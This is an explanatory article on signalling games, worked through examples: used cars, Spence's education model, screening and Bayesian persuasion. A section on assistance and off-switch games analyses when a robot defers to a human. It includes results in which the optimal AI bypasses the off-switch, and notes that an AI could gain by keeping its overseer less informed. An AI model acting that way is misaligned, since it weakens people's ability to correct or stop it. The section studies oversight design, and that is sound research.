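# Signalling games and costly signals: how uninformed observers read informed actors

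## What a signalling game is

A signalling game is a mathematical model of an encounter between two parties, one of whom knows something that the other does not. The informed party acts first. The uninformed party sees the action, uses it to guess what the informed party knows, and responds in a way that affects them both. Economists use these games to study hiring and insurance, biologists use them to study courtship displays, and philosophers use them to study how words get their meanings.

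An observer can see an action but not the knowledge or motive behind it. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) begins with everyday examples: a framed degree in a doctor's office, a celebrity's endorsement of a cosmetic, and a telephone message from an old friend. The degree shows that the doctor trained somewhere, but not that the doctor is good. The manufacturer probably paid the celebrity, who may not even use the product. The friend may want to talk over old times or to ask a favour, and a misleading message takes almost no effort to leave. How much the observer should conclude from an action depends on how readily someone with less to offer, or with a different motive, would have done the same thing.

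### Players, moves and payoffs

The informed party is the *sender* and the uninformed party is the *receiver*. The sender's *type*, written t, is whatever it privately knows or is, such as its ability, information or objective. The receiver starts with a *prior*, a probability π(t) for each type the sender might be, and the standard model assumes that both sides know these probabilities. The word "sender" is slightly misleading because it suggests an intention to communicate. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) points out that people who acquire an education need not think of themselves as signalling, even if employers draw conclusions from it.

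First, chance picks the sender's type t according to the prior. The sender learns t and chooses a *signal* s, which can be any observable action available to it. The receiver sees s but not t, and chooses a *response* a. The game then ends and each side receives a *payoff*, a number that measures how well it has done: U_S(t, s, a) for the sender and U_R(t, s, a) for the receiver. Because the sender's payoff depends on both s and t, a signal can be costly, meaning that it lowers the sender's payoff, and it can lower the payoff more for one type than for another.

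In a signalling game, the sender's strategy lists what each possible type of sender would do, because the receiver does not know the sender's type and has to reason about all of them. The receiver's strategy lists a response to every possible signal, including signals it never expects to see.

Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, illustrate the set-up with a used car. The seller knows whether the car is good (a "peach") or bad (a "lemon"), but buyers do not. The seller cannot prove the car's quality but can offer a warranty. Competing buyers bid the price up to what they believe the car is worth. Suppose, using invented figures, that a peach is worth 10,000 dollars to a buyer and a lemon 4,000, and that 40 per cent of such cars are peaches. The seller will sell with or without a warranty. Honouring one would cost the owner of a peach 1,000 dollars in repairs, and the owner of a lemon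 much more. For simplicity, suppose also that buyers place no value on the repairs, so the warranty matters to them only as evidence of quality. The type is the car's quality, the signal is the warranty or its absence, the response is the price, and the seller's payoff is the price minus the cost of any repairs.

### From prior to posterior

Once the receiver has seen the signal, it revises its prior into a *posterior*, written μ(t | s), by Bayes' rule. If σ(s | t) is the probability that type t sends signal s, then

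μ(t | s) = σ(s | t) π(t) ÷ Σ σ(s | t′) π(t′),

where the sum runs over every possible type t′. The top line is the chance that the sender is of type t and sends s. The bottom line is the chance of seeing s at all, which Battigalli (2023), in *Signaling Games and Equilibrium*, calls its predictive probability.

Suppose that every owner of a peach offers a warranty, and so does one lemon owner in three. Out of 100 cars, 40 are peaches with a warranty and 20 are lemons with a warranty. A buyer who sees a warranty should therefore put the chance of a peach at 40 in 60, or two thirds, up from 0.4. The formula gives the same result: (1 × 0.4) ÷ (1 × 0.4 + ⅓ × 0.6) = ⅔. A car with a warranty is worth 8,000 dollars to the buyer on average. A car without one is certainly a lemon, worth 4,000.

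If every lemon owner had also offered a warranty, the posterior would have stayed at 0.4. A signal shifts the receiver's beliefs only to the extent that the types differ in how often they send it. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, treats the size of that shift as the natural measure of the information a signal carries.

To infer anything about a seller from a warranty, the buyer must know how often each kind of seller offers one. But sellers decide whether to offer one by predicting what buyers will infer from it. Because each side's behaviour depends on the other's, game theorists look for an equilibrium, a combination of strategies and beliefs that are consistent with one another.

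### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

The usual solution for signalling games is the *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. It consists of a sender strategy σ, a receiver strategy α, and a set of beliefs μ, where α(a | s) is the probability of response a after signal s. The strategies and beliefs must together meet three conditions.

1. Each type of sender does as well as it can, given how the receiver will respond. For every t, any s with σ(s | t) > 0 maximises Σₐ α(a | s) U_S(t, s, a).
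2. The receiver does as well as it can, given its beliefs, after every signal, whether or not anyone sends it. For every s, any a with α(a | s) > 0 maximises Σₜ μ(t | s) U_R(t, s, a).
3. Beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Whenever Σₜ σ(s | t) π(t) > 0, μ(t | s) is the posterior given by the formula above.

Kreps and Sobel call the same conditions "sequential equilibrium", and Battigalli treats the two names as interchangeable for games of this kind.

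Perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires the receiver to respond optimally "after every signal", including signals that are never sent. The older and weaker Nash equilibrium requires only that neither side could gain by changing its own strategy while the other's stays fixed, so the receiver can plan any response to a signal that never comes. In Kreps and Sobel's example, the receiver threatens to "blow up the world" if it sees a certain signal. The sender avoids that signal, so the receiver never has to carry out the threat. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium excludes this threat because blowing up the world is not the receiver's best response under any belief about the sender.

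Wolitzky (2024), in *Signaling Games*, sorts these equilibria into separating, pooling and semi-separating ones, and the used car can produce all of them.

In a *separating equilibrium* each type acts differently, so the action reveals the type. Suppose the warranty costs a lemon owner 7,000 dollars, only peach owners offer it, and buyers pay 10,000 for a car with a warranty and 4,000 for a car without one. A peach owner nets 9,000 by offering the warranty, compared with 4,000 without it. A lemon owner who offered it would net only 3,000, so lemon owners also do better by keeping to their current choice. Nobody gains by changing their behaviour, and the buyers' beliefs are correct.

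In a *pooling equilibrium* all types act alike, so the action reveals nothing. This can happen with the same costs as before. If no seller offers a warranty, buyers learn nothing from its absence and pay the average value, 0.4 × 10,000 + 0.6 × 4,000 = 6,400. Suppose buyers would also treat an unexpected warranty as no evidence either way, and would pay 6,400 for that car too. A peach owner who offered one would then clear 5,400 instead of 6,400, and a lemon owner would lose money, so nobody offers one. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, describe the same outcome for signs in general. They note that if the sender produces the same sign whatever it observes, the receiver's best reply is its best all-purpose act.

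In a *semi-separating equilibrium*, the action only partly reveals the type. If the lemon owner's warranty cost falls to 4,000 dollars, full separation fails, because a lemon owner would clear 6,000 by copying the peach owners and only 4,000 otherwise. At this cost, the behaviour in the Bayes' rule example is an equilibrium. All the peach owners and a third of the lemon owners offer warranties, and buyers pay 8,000 for a car with a warranty and 4,000 for one without. Lemon owners clear 4,000 either way, so they are indifferent. Peach owners clear 7,000 with a warranty, more than the 4,000 they would get without one. The fraction has to be a third because if more lemon owners copied, the price with a warranty would fall and none of them would want to copy, while if fewer did, the price would rise and all of them would.

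In *Some dynamics of signaling games*, Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues discuss a "hybrid" equilibrium of this partial kind, in which senders use the signal reliably some of the time and receivers heed it some of the time. They note that most of the literature on costly signals has overlooked it, although it conveys some information at a lower cost than full separation does.

### Beliefs about actions that nobody takes

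With the lemon owner's cost at 7,000 dollars, the car market has both a separating and a pooling equilibrium. The cars, costs and prior are the same in both, but buyers would interpret a warranty differently. In the pooling equilibrium no seller offers a warranty, so the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero and the formula gives no answer. The definition therefore allows the receiver to hold any belief after such a signal, provided that its response makes sense given that belief. Game theorists call this an *off-path belief* because it concerns a point that play never reaches.

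These idle beliefs can decide the outcome. Pooling survives in the car market as long as buyers would pay no more than 7,400 dollars for a car with a warranty, which means they would put the chance of a peach at about 57 per cent or less. If they took a warranty as proof of a peach, they would pay 10,000 dollars, peach owners would offer warranties, and pooling would end. Kreps and Sobel write that a receiver who can no longer credibly threaten a drastic action may still threaten "with beliefs", by thinking the worst of anyone who does something unexpected. According to Wolitzky, signalling games often have many equilibria because these beliefs are so loosely constrained, and game theorists have proposed various rules to restrict them.

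Experience also may not correct a mistaken off-path belief. Spence observed that if no applicant ever has a certain level of education, employers get no data that could contradict their beliefs about such applicants.

### Signals and indices

Spence used *signal* for an observable characteristic that a person can alter and *index* for one that a person cannot, borrowing both terms from Robert Jervis's book *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Education is a signal, while race and sex are indices. Age is also an index, because it changes but a person cannot control the change. Spence counted criminal and service records as indices too because, although they reflect past choices, nobody can now alter them.

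The line between a signal and an index depends partly on incentives. Spence's example is home ownership in the market for loans. People can buy houses, but a house costs far more than they would gain by looking like better borrowers, so nobody buys one for that purpose. A lender can therefore treat ownership as an index, although in principle people could manipulate it.

Bayes' rule works for both indices and signals, but rewarding a signal can change the probabilities that go into the rule. If an employer begins to favour older applicants, nobody becomes older as a result, and the link between age and ability in the population stays the same. If the employer favours a certificate instead, more applicants will soon have one, including some who would not have bothered before, so the old statistics on what a certificate predicts may no longer hold. An observer who mistakes a signal for an index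 will trust those statistics for too long.

Indices can still affect how signals work. Spence considered men and women with the same spread of ability and the same costs of education, so employers could infer nothing about ability from sex alone. But employers can still interpret each group's education separately, and each group can settle into its own equilibrium. Able women might then need more education than equally able men to earn the same wage, and employers would never see evidence against this double standard.

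### Origins

The theory has roots in philosophy, economics and biology. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis wanted to explain how words can have their meanings by convention when people could hardly have agreed on those meanings without already having words. He answered that a convention is a self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) traces in part to Thomas Schelling's work on strategy. In Lewis's best-known example, the sexton of a Boston church sees how the British army is coming and signals to Paul Revere by hanging one lantern if it is coming by land and two if by sea. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, model this as a game in which both men score 1 if Revere reads the lanterns by the code the sexton is using and 0 if he does not. The reverse code would work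 equally well, so two lanterns mean "by sea" only because the two men's plans match. Both men want the same outcome, so neither has any reason to deceive the other.

Spence studied a case without that harmony. All job applicants want the employer to think highly of them, whatever their ability, but Spence argued that education can still inform the employer if it costs able applicants less. He described this as a loop rather than a formal game. Employers' beliefs determine the wages they offer, those wages influence how much education applicants acquire, and the performance of the people hired then confirms or contradicts the employers' beliefs. An equilibrium is a set of beliefs that this loop leaves unchanged. According to Kreps and Sobel, early economic work on such problems reached conflicting conclusions, and formal game theory in the 1980s showed that the conflicts came from unstated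 differences in how each author had set up the situation.

In *Mate Selection* (1975), the biologist Amotz Zahavi asked why peahens should prefer males with enormous tails. A long, bright tail attracts predators and makes them harder to escape. Zahavi proposed that the tail is informative because only a male of high quality could carry such a burden and survive. He presented his cases as illustrations, not proof, and this "handicap principle" is still disputed. Számadó and colleagues, in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (2023), object that biologists have never agreed on how to define or test it.

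Huttegger and colleagues place these games on a scale according to how far the interests of sender and receiver agree. Lewis's games are at one end, where both always want the same response. At the other end, the response that suits the sender never suits the receiver, so there is little reason to expect signals to carry information. Spence's applicants and Zahavi's peacocks fall in between, where a difference in costs between types can make it worthwhile to signal honestly but not dishonestly.

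## Deciding who is informed and which model applies

In the used-car game, the seller knew the car's quality, moved first and bore the cost of the warranty. Changing any of these may require a different model. Before writing down payoffs, a modeller has to establish who holds the private information, who moves first, whether the signal affects payoffs, whether the receiver can verify it, and whether the sender can commit in advance to a way of reporting.

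| Model | Who moves first | What can make the signal informative | Used-car example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling | The informed party | Its net cost differs between types | The seller offers a warranty |
| Screening | The uninformed party | Different types choose different offers | Buyers post one price for cars with a warranty and another for cars without |
| Cheap talk | The informed party | Shared interests alone | The seller says the car runs well |
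| Disclosure | The informed party | The receiver can check it | The seller shows or withholds a genuine inspection report |
| Bayesian persuasion | The sender, before learning the facts | The sender has committed to a test and to reporting its result | The seller publicly orders an inspection and must publish the outcome |

Wolitzky separates signalling from cheap talk by asking whether the sender's action enters the payoffs. The owner of a private firm who keeps a large share of the stock when the firm goes public is signalling, because holding the stock is costly, while an owner who only praises the firm is engaging in cheap talk. Some cases fall in between, such as when a sender who lies is punished or feels guilty. A statement then has a cost that depends on the truth, and the modeller should include that cost in the payoffs.

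### When the uninformed party moves first

In *Sorting Out the Differences Between Signaling and Screening Models*, Stiglitz and Weiss (1990) call a game *signalling* if the informed players move first and *screening* if the uninformed players do. The order matters even when costs and information stay the same. In the car market's pooling equilibrium, for example, every car sold for 6,400 dollars, and a warranty would have cost a peach owner 1,000 dollars and a lemon owner 7,000.

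Pooling breaks down if the buyers post their offers first. If they all offer 6,400 for any car, one of them can also offer 9,000 for a car with a warranty. Peach owners would accept, because they would keep 8,000 after warranty costs. Lemon owners would keep only 2,000, so they would take the 6,400 instead. The buyer would get cars worth 10,000 for 9,000. Pessimistic beliefs about warranties cannot sustain pooling here, because the buyer who designs the offer can work out who will accept it.

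Stiglitz and Weiss show that, under a condition on how the types' costs compare and some technical assumptions, every outcome of the screening game is also an outcome of the corresponding signalling game, though the signalling game may have other outcomes too. Without those conditions, some contracts in a screening game can make money while others lose it, whereas every contract in their signalling games breaks even.

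Sometimes screening leaves no equilibrium at all, a result that the encyclopedia article *Screening And Signaling Games* traces to work by Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz in 1976. For example, suppose that 90 per cent of the cars are peaches, so that the average car is worth 9,400 dollars, and that a warranty can be of any length, with a cost proportional to its length. Lemon owners will not copy a warranty of six sevenths of the full length, because it would cost them 6,000 and leave them with 4,000, the price of a known lemon. Peach owners who give that warranty keep about 9,143 after paying for it. But a rival buyer can offer 9,200 for any car without a warranty, which every owner will accept, and make an average of 200 a car.

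A rival offer can break pooling too. If buyers pay 9,400 for every car, a rival can offer 9,600 for one with a tenth of the full warranty. Peach owners would net 9,500 after warranty costs and switch, while lemon owners would net 8,900 and stay.

### When the sender can commit

In Bayesian persuasion, the sender needs no private information. The sender chooses how to gather information and cannot hide or distort the results. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the correct verdict. Both initially believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, so without further evidence the judge acquits.

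The prosecutor chooses an investigation, and the law requires a full report of its outcome. The best investigation for the prosecutor always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and does so with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. After an incriminating result, the judge's posterior is

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5.

The judge is then indifferent and, by assumption, convicts. The prosecutor wins 60 per cent of cases even though only 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and the judge knows exactly how the investigation works. This strategy succeeds only because the prosecutor cannot alter the report. A prosecutor able to alter it would claim guilt every time, and the judge would go back to acquitting.

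Modellers should therefore ask what holds the sender to the plan. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to the law requiring American prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused, and to clinical trials whose designs researchers must register before enrolling anyone. They also prove that a sender who can commit gains at least as much as in any other communication game with the same preferences and prior, so assuming commitment where there is none tends to overstate what a sender can achieve.

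Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, turned a single laboratory game into three of these models by changing its rules. An urn holds one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns 2 dollars for guessing the colour of the drawn ball, and the sender earns 2 dollars whenever the guess is red. In theory:

- If the sender can say anything and cannot commit, the receiver ignores the message and guesses blue, so the sender never wins.
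- If the sender can only show the true colour or stay silent, the receiver takes silence to mean blue. The receiver is always right, and the sender wins a third of the time.
- If the sender can commit, the best plan is to report red for every red ball and for half the blue ones. The sender then wins two thirds of the time.

The correlation between the ball's colour and the guess should be 0, 1 and ½ respectively. The researchers ran versions of the game with 384 students and calculated how well an ideal Bayesian receiver could have guessed from the senders' messages. When commitment was so weak that theory predicts the same results as with none, the correlations were 0.00 for unverifiable messages and 0.90 for verifiable ones. With full commitment, theory predicts 0.50 for both, but the correlations were 0.34 and 0.77. Commitment moved behaviour in the predicted directions, though by less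 than predicted, and some senders seemed not to notice that they had it. A model that assumes people exploit commitment fully will probably overstate its effect.

### The human as sender

Models of humans and robots differ in who is informed. In an *assistance game*, a human and a robot share a payoff, but only the human knows what it is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) lists three principles behind these games: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about them, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. The human is therefore the sender, the preferences are the type, and the robot is the receiver. Other models reverse the roles, so the robot knows its objective and the human has to infer it.

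The best-known assistance game concerns the *off-switch problem*, which is whether a robot would let a human turn it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the game in 2017. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) recasts it using a robot that helps someone cook risotto. The game has four steps.

1. Chance draws the human's type. This consists of a utility function ν, which gives the value of each recipe to the human, and random noise that sometimes leads the human to pick the worse of two recipes.
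2. The human sends a message, which is a record of past choices, such as preferring 6.5 units of butter to 3.5.
3. The robot updates its beliefs about ν and considers a new recipe x alongside the best recipe known so far, o. It can make x immediately, do nothing, which leaves o in place, or defer to the human.
4. If the robot defers, the human either lets it make x or switches it off, which also leaves o in place.

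Both players receive the human's true value for the recipe that results. The human's final move is an addition to the standard signalling game.

In the basic version, each type can send only one message, because tastes and noise fix the choices. The record of those choices is therefore closer to an index than to a signal in Spence's sense. If the human can choose what to report, the human does best by reporting honestly, because a robot with the same payoff will use the truth to the human's advantage. Honesty may not be best in a single encounter if the human's choices are randomly noisy.

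### Why the robot's uncertainty matters

In a smaller version with invented numbers, the robot reads the record and estimates a 60 per cent chance that x is 10 points better than o and a 40 per cent chance that it is 10 points worse. Relative to o, making x immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and doing nothing is worth 0. A human who never makes mistakes would allow x only when it is better, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

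If the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10(1 − ε) − 0.4 × 10ε = 6 − 10ε.

This is more than 2 as long as ε is below 0.4. But a robot that is certain x is better expects 10 from acting and only 10(1 − ε) from deferring. It has nothing to learn from the human, so it acts alone if there is any chance the human will make a mistake. If the human never errs, the robot is indifferent between acting and deferring.

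Benavoli and colleagues prove the same pattern for continuous beliefs. Let the robot's posterior for ν(x) − ν(o) be a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in the human's valuation of each recipe. Relative to o, their formula for the value of deferring becomes

mΦ(m/D) + (s²/D)φ(m/D), with D = √(s² + 2σ²),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. The robot defers if this is at least as large as both m, the value of acting, and 0, the value of doing nothing. If s is zero and the human is fallible, the second term vanishes and the first is only a fraction of m, so deferring is never best. If σ is zero and the robot is uncertain, deferring is always best. With a fallible human, then, uncertainty is necessary for deference but does not guarantee it.

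The paper treats a robot that does not defer as one that disables its off-switch, assuming that the robot would otherwise carry out its proposal. It also reports 1,000 simulations in which robots learned from 30 noisy choices. Robots that kept only a best estimate of the human's utility never deferred, while those that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. A single estimate leaves no uncertainty by construction, so the simulations illustrate the theorem more than they test it.

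Message costs make deference harder to sustain because deferring takes one more message than acting, the human's reply. In the example, a cost of 1 reduces the value of deferring to an infallible human from 6 to 5, which is still more than 2. But a robot with no uncertainty was at best indifferent between deferring and acting, so any message cost makes it act alone. The authors conclude that a human who values the off-switch should not penalise the robot for communicating.

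What an observer infers also depends on which messages the informed person is allowed to send. People who train language models often ask human raters to choose the better of two answers. In their later paper, Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person forced to choose between options they cannot compare will look error-prone to the robot, because they may choose differently on different occasions. The robot could then have less reason to defer, even though the person made no mistake. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they cannot compare the options.

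### When the AI also has private information

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption but keep the shared payoff. In their File Deletion Game, a human wants an AI to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code it has written is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Leaving the code unrun is worth 0, and running it is worth:

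| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from the request. On version 1.0 the human expects (3 − 5) ÷ 2 = −1 from running it and refuses. On version 2.0 the human expects (−1 + 5) ÷ 2 = 2 and agrees. The average payoff is 1.

The human and the AI can do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code then yields 1 on average. Asking becomes a signal from the AI that the code is modern, and the human allows it only on version 2.0, which yields 2.5 on average. The overall payoff is 1.75, the highest possible. So even with a perfectly rational human and a shared payoff, the best plan has the AI bypass the off-switch half the time.

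Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI has no useful information beyond what the human has, as in the original game, it can always defer without loss. If the human has no useful information beyond what the AI has, the AI never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less.

The example has three equally likely versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two equally likely types of code, A and B. Running A is worth +1, −2 and +3 on the three versions, and running B is worth −5, +3 and +3. If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the AI always to ask, for an average payoff of 1. If the human sees the whole number, the AI should run A without asking and ask only about B, for an average of 4/3. The human can then block B on version 1.0 and allow it on the other two, but only if every request is about B.

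Communication has similarly uneven effects. If the AI can report everything it has observed, always deferring is again optimal, but opening a limited channel can reduce deference. These are existence results based on constructed cases, and how often such cases arise in practice remains open. The results also assume a single round, free human feedback and players who coordinate perfectly.

### Assigning the private information to the wrong party

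In the File Deletion Game, the human and the AI average a payoff of 1.75 when the designer recognises that both have useful information. If the designer assumes that only the human does, the AI will always ask, and the average falls to 1. If the designer assumes that only the AI does, the AI will decide alone. It will run legacy code and gain nothing on average from modern code, so the average falls to 0.5.

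The error can also make a warning useless. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. The operator knows how much each outcome matters, but only the robot can see whether the shelf is sound. The grab is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not, and the operator puts the chance of a faulty shelf at 0.30. The expected value of the grab is then 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so the operator would approve it.

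Suppose the robot sees that the shelf is faulty and can ask for a decision, which adds 100 to the loss. If the operator treats the request as routine, the estimate stays at +49 and the operator approves the grab anyway, so the robot does not ask and the shelf collapses. If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it sees a hazard, the request raises the operator's probability of a fault from 0.30 to 1. The operator then stops the grab, and the loss is 100 instead of 840.

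Garber and colleagues find that giving a human better information can lower the payoff the human and the AI share if the human ignores what the AI's decision to defer implies. The AI could then do better by keeping the human less informed, even though both have the same goal.

Benavoli and colleagues also assume that the human and the robot share a payoff. Their theorems no longer apply if the robot has its own objective that the human cannot see. The human is then the receiver. When the robot defers, the human has to ask whether a robot with a different objective would have deferred too.

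## Working out when a costly action separates the types

Whether a different type would have taken the same action depends on what that type would have gained and what the action would have cost it. In simple cases this can be worked out with arithmetic, and the standard example is Spence's model of education.

Spence imagined an employer facing two groups of job applicants. A member of Group I produces 1 and a member of Group II produces 2. Applicants know which group they belong to, but the employer does not. Group I makes up a fraction q of the population. Anyone can acquire an amount y of education, which costs y in Group I and y/2 in Group II, counting effort and time as well as fees. The employer pays each applicant what it expects someone with that much education to produce. The example assumes that education adds nothing to output, which isolates its effect as a signal.

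### The two incentive conditions

Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least y* units of education belongs to Group II and everyone else to Group I. It therefore pays a wage of 2 at or above y* and 1 below it. Applicants will choose either 0 or y*, because any other amount costs more without raising the wage.

A member of Group I earns 1 with no education and would net 2 − y* by copying Group II. Staying at 0 is better if

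1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1.

A member of Group II nets 2 − y*/2 by reaching the threshold and 1 by stopping at 0. Reaching it is better if

2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2.

So the groups separate, and hiring confirms the employer's beliefs, for any threshold between 1 and 2. Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, gives the range for any two productivities f₁ < f₂ and any unit costs c₁ > c₂:

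(f₂ − f₁) ÷ c₁ < y* < (f₂ − f₁) ÷ c₂.

The employer sorts applicants perfectly at every threshold in the range, so raising the threshold gives it no extra information and only increases Group II's signalling costs. In Spence's example of a double standard, the threshold is 1.1 for men and 1.9 for women, so able men would net 1.45 and equally able women 1.05.

### Who gains from signalling

If nobody could signal, the employer would pay everyone the average product, q × 1 + (1 − q) × 2 = 2 − q. With equal groups, that wage is 1.5. If the groups instead separate at y* = 1.5, Group I earns 1 and Group II nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. Both groups are worse off than without signals, although no individual could do better by changing only their own choice. An able applicant who skipped education, for example, would earn only 1. The average net return falls from 1.5 to 1.125 because half the applicants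 each spend 0.75 on education.

Group I always loses from separation. Group II gains if 2 − y*/2 is more than 2 − q, or y* < 2q. Since y* must also exceed 1, this can happen only if q is above one half, meaning the able applicants in Group II are a minority. For example, if Group I makes up 80 per cent of the population, the wage without signals is 1.2, and a threshold of 1.5 leaves Group II slightly better off at 1.25. With costs of a₁y and a₂y, Spence's condition for Group II to gain in at least one separating equilibrium becomes q > a₂/a₁, so the greater Group II's cost advantage, the larger its share of the population can be while it still gains.

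The loss is most striking when nearly everyone is able. If only one applicant in a hundred belongs to Group I, the wage without signals is 1.99, yet members of Group II net no more than 1.5 in any separating equilibrium. If that one per cent disappeared, nobody would need education. Kreps and Sobel consider this perhaps the least appealing feature of the theory, since one would expect the harm done by a few bad types to shrink with their number.

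If employers posted their offers first, a rival's pooling offer could undo this outcome, as it did in the used-car market. *Silver Signals*, Riley's (2001) survey of the field, explains that separation survives such offers only if able workers are not too common or their cost advantage is large enough. With Spence's numbers, the threshold is again q = ½.

### Education that conveys nothing

The same market also has pooling equilibria, including one in which nobody gets any education. The employer would pay 2 to anyone at or above y*, but it treats applicants below y* as random draws from the population and pays them 2 − q. Group II stays at 0 if 2 − q > 2 − y*/2, or y* > 2q, and Group I, whose costs are higher, then stays there too. With groups of equal size and a threshold of 1.5, a Group II applicant would net 1.25 with education and 1.5 without it. A threshold of 1.5 can therefore support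 either separation or pooling, depending on whether the employer pays uneducated applicants 1 or 1.5.

In another pooling equilibrium, everybody buys education. The employer assumes that anyone below y* belongs to Group I and pays them 1. It treats anyone at or above y* as a random draw and pays them 2 − q. Members of Group I buy y* if 2 − q − y* > 1, that is, if y* < 1 − q. Members of Group II, for whom education costs half as much, then buy it too.

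With equal groups and y* = 0.4, everyone earns 1.5. Group I nets 1.1 and Group II nets 1.3, while anyone who dropped out would get 1. Every applicant is therefore better off getting the qualification, though the employer learns nothing from it. Spence points out that this equilibrium does not need a difference in costs. If education cost both groups y, everyone would still buy 0.4 units. So an outsider who sees that employers insist on a certificate cannot conclude from this alone that it distinguishes between applicants.

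### The single-crossing condition

In Spence's example an extra unit of education always costs Group II half as much as Group I. The *single-crossing condition* generalises this: one type always finds an increase in the signal less costly, relative to its reward, than another type does. In Sobel's formal version, types run from low to high. For any higher type t′ > t and any larger signal s′ > s,

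if U_S(t, s′, a′) ≥ U_S(t, s, a), then U_S(t′, s′, a′) > U_S(t′, s, a).

Under the single-crossing condition, whenever a low type is willing to send a larger signal in return for a better response, a high type strictly prefers to do so. The name comes from a graph with education on the horizontal axis and the wage on the vertical axis. A line joining combinations that a member of Group I finds equally good rises by 1 for each unit of education, and a Group II line rises by ½, so a Group I line crosses a Group II line only once.

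Kreps and Sobel show that under this condition, in equilibrium, a higher type never sends a smaller signal than a lower type. The two may still send the same signal, so the condition does not rule out pooling.

Separation in Spence's model depends on this difference in costs. If education cost both groups y, any threshold worth reaching for Group II would be worth reaching for Group I too. But the difference is not enough, as Spence showed with a case where education comes only in lumps of one or three units. Three units would cost a member of Group II 1.5, more than the 1 they would gain. One unit would cost a member of Group I exactly 1, so they would net 1 whether or not they copied Group II.

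Spence counted that tie as a failure because his conditions require a strict preference. If indifferent applicants always stayed at 0, one unit would be just enough to separate the groups. Reducing the smaller amount on offer to 0.9 units removes the ambiguity, because a member of Group I would then net 1.1 by copying Group II, compared with 1 by staying at 0. Separation fails because no amount on offer lies between 1 and 2, even though each amount still costs Group II half as much as it costs Group I.

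Single crossing can also fail where abler people have lower costs, because their rewards may be smaller too. *Signaling Under Double-Crossing Preferences* (Chen, Ishida and Suen, 2022) describes workers who will also take a test. Those who pass are promoted whatever their reputation, so reputation matters only to those who fail. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a good reputation is worth 2 to someone who fails. An average worker fails half the time and a star one time in ten. The education that earns the reputation costs the average worker 0.5 and the star 0.3. The average worker has an expected benefit of 1 and gets the education, while the star has an expected benefit of only 0.2 and does not. An employer who assumed single crossing would mistake the star for a weak candidate.

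In Chen and colleagues' general model, the condition holds for small signals and reverses for large ones. Workers below some ability level fully reveal their ability. Above that level, the signal first rises with ability and then falls, so some of the most able workers send the same signal as much less able ones.

### The least-cost separating equilibrium

In the *least-cost separating equilibrium*, each type sends the least costly signal that the type below it would not want to copy. In Spence's example, the threshold falls to 1. Members of Group I are then indifferent between 0 and 1, and by assumption they stay at 0. Group II nets 1.5. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), a Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences background paper to the economics prize that Spence shared that year, describes this as the most efficient of the signalling equilibria. Game theorists have argued that it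 can be expected to prevail over the others, though not all are convinced.

Sobel constructs the equilibrium one type at a time, starting with the lowest. Suppose three types have productivities of 1, 2 and 3, and education level y costs them y, y/2 and y/3 respectively. Wolitzky also sets each type's cost equal to y divided by its productivity.

1. Type 1 buys no education and earns 1, because the employer could not think any worse of it.
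2. Type 2 has to deter type 1. This requires 2 − y ≤ 1, so type 2 buys 1 unit and nets 2 − ½ = 1.5.
3. Type 3 has to deter type 2, which already nets 1.5. This requires 3 − y/2 ≤ 1.5, so type 3 buys 3 units and nets 3 − 1 = 2.

The net returns confirm that nobody gains by switching:

| | No education, wage 1 | 1 unit, wage 2 | 3 units, wage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | **1** | 1 | 0 |
| Type 2 | 1 | **1.5** | 1.5 |
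| Type 3 | 1 | 1.67 | **2** |

Types 1 and 2 are each indifferent between their own choice, in bold, and that of the next type up. If θₖ is the productivity of the k-th type, the same reasoning gives

yₖ = yₖ₋₁ + (θₖ − θₖ₋₁) × θₖ₋₁.

The formula compares only neighbouring types. Single crossing justifies this, because a signal too costly for type 2 to copy is even less attractive to type 1. Chen and colleagues warn that without single crossing, checking neighbours may not be enough.

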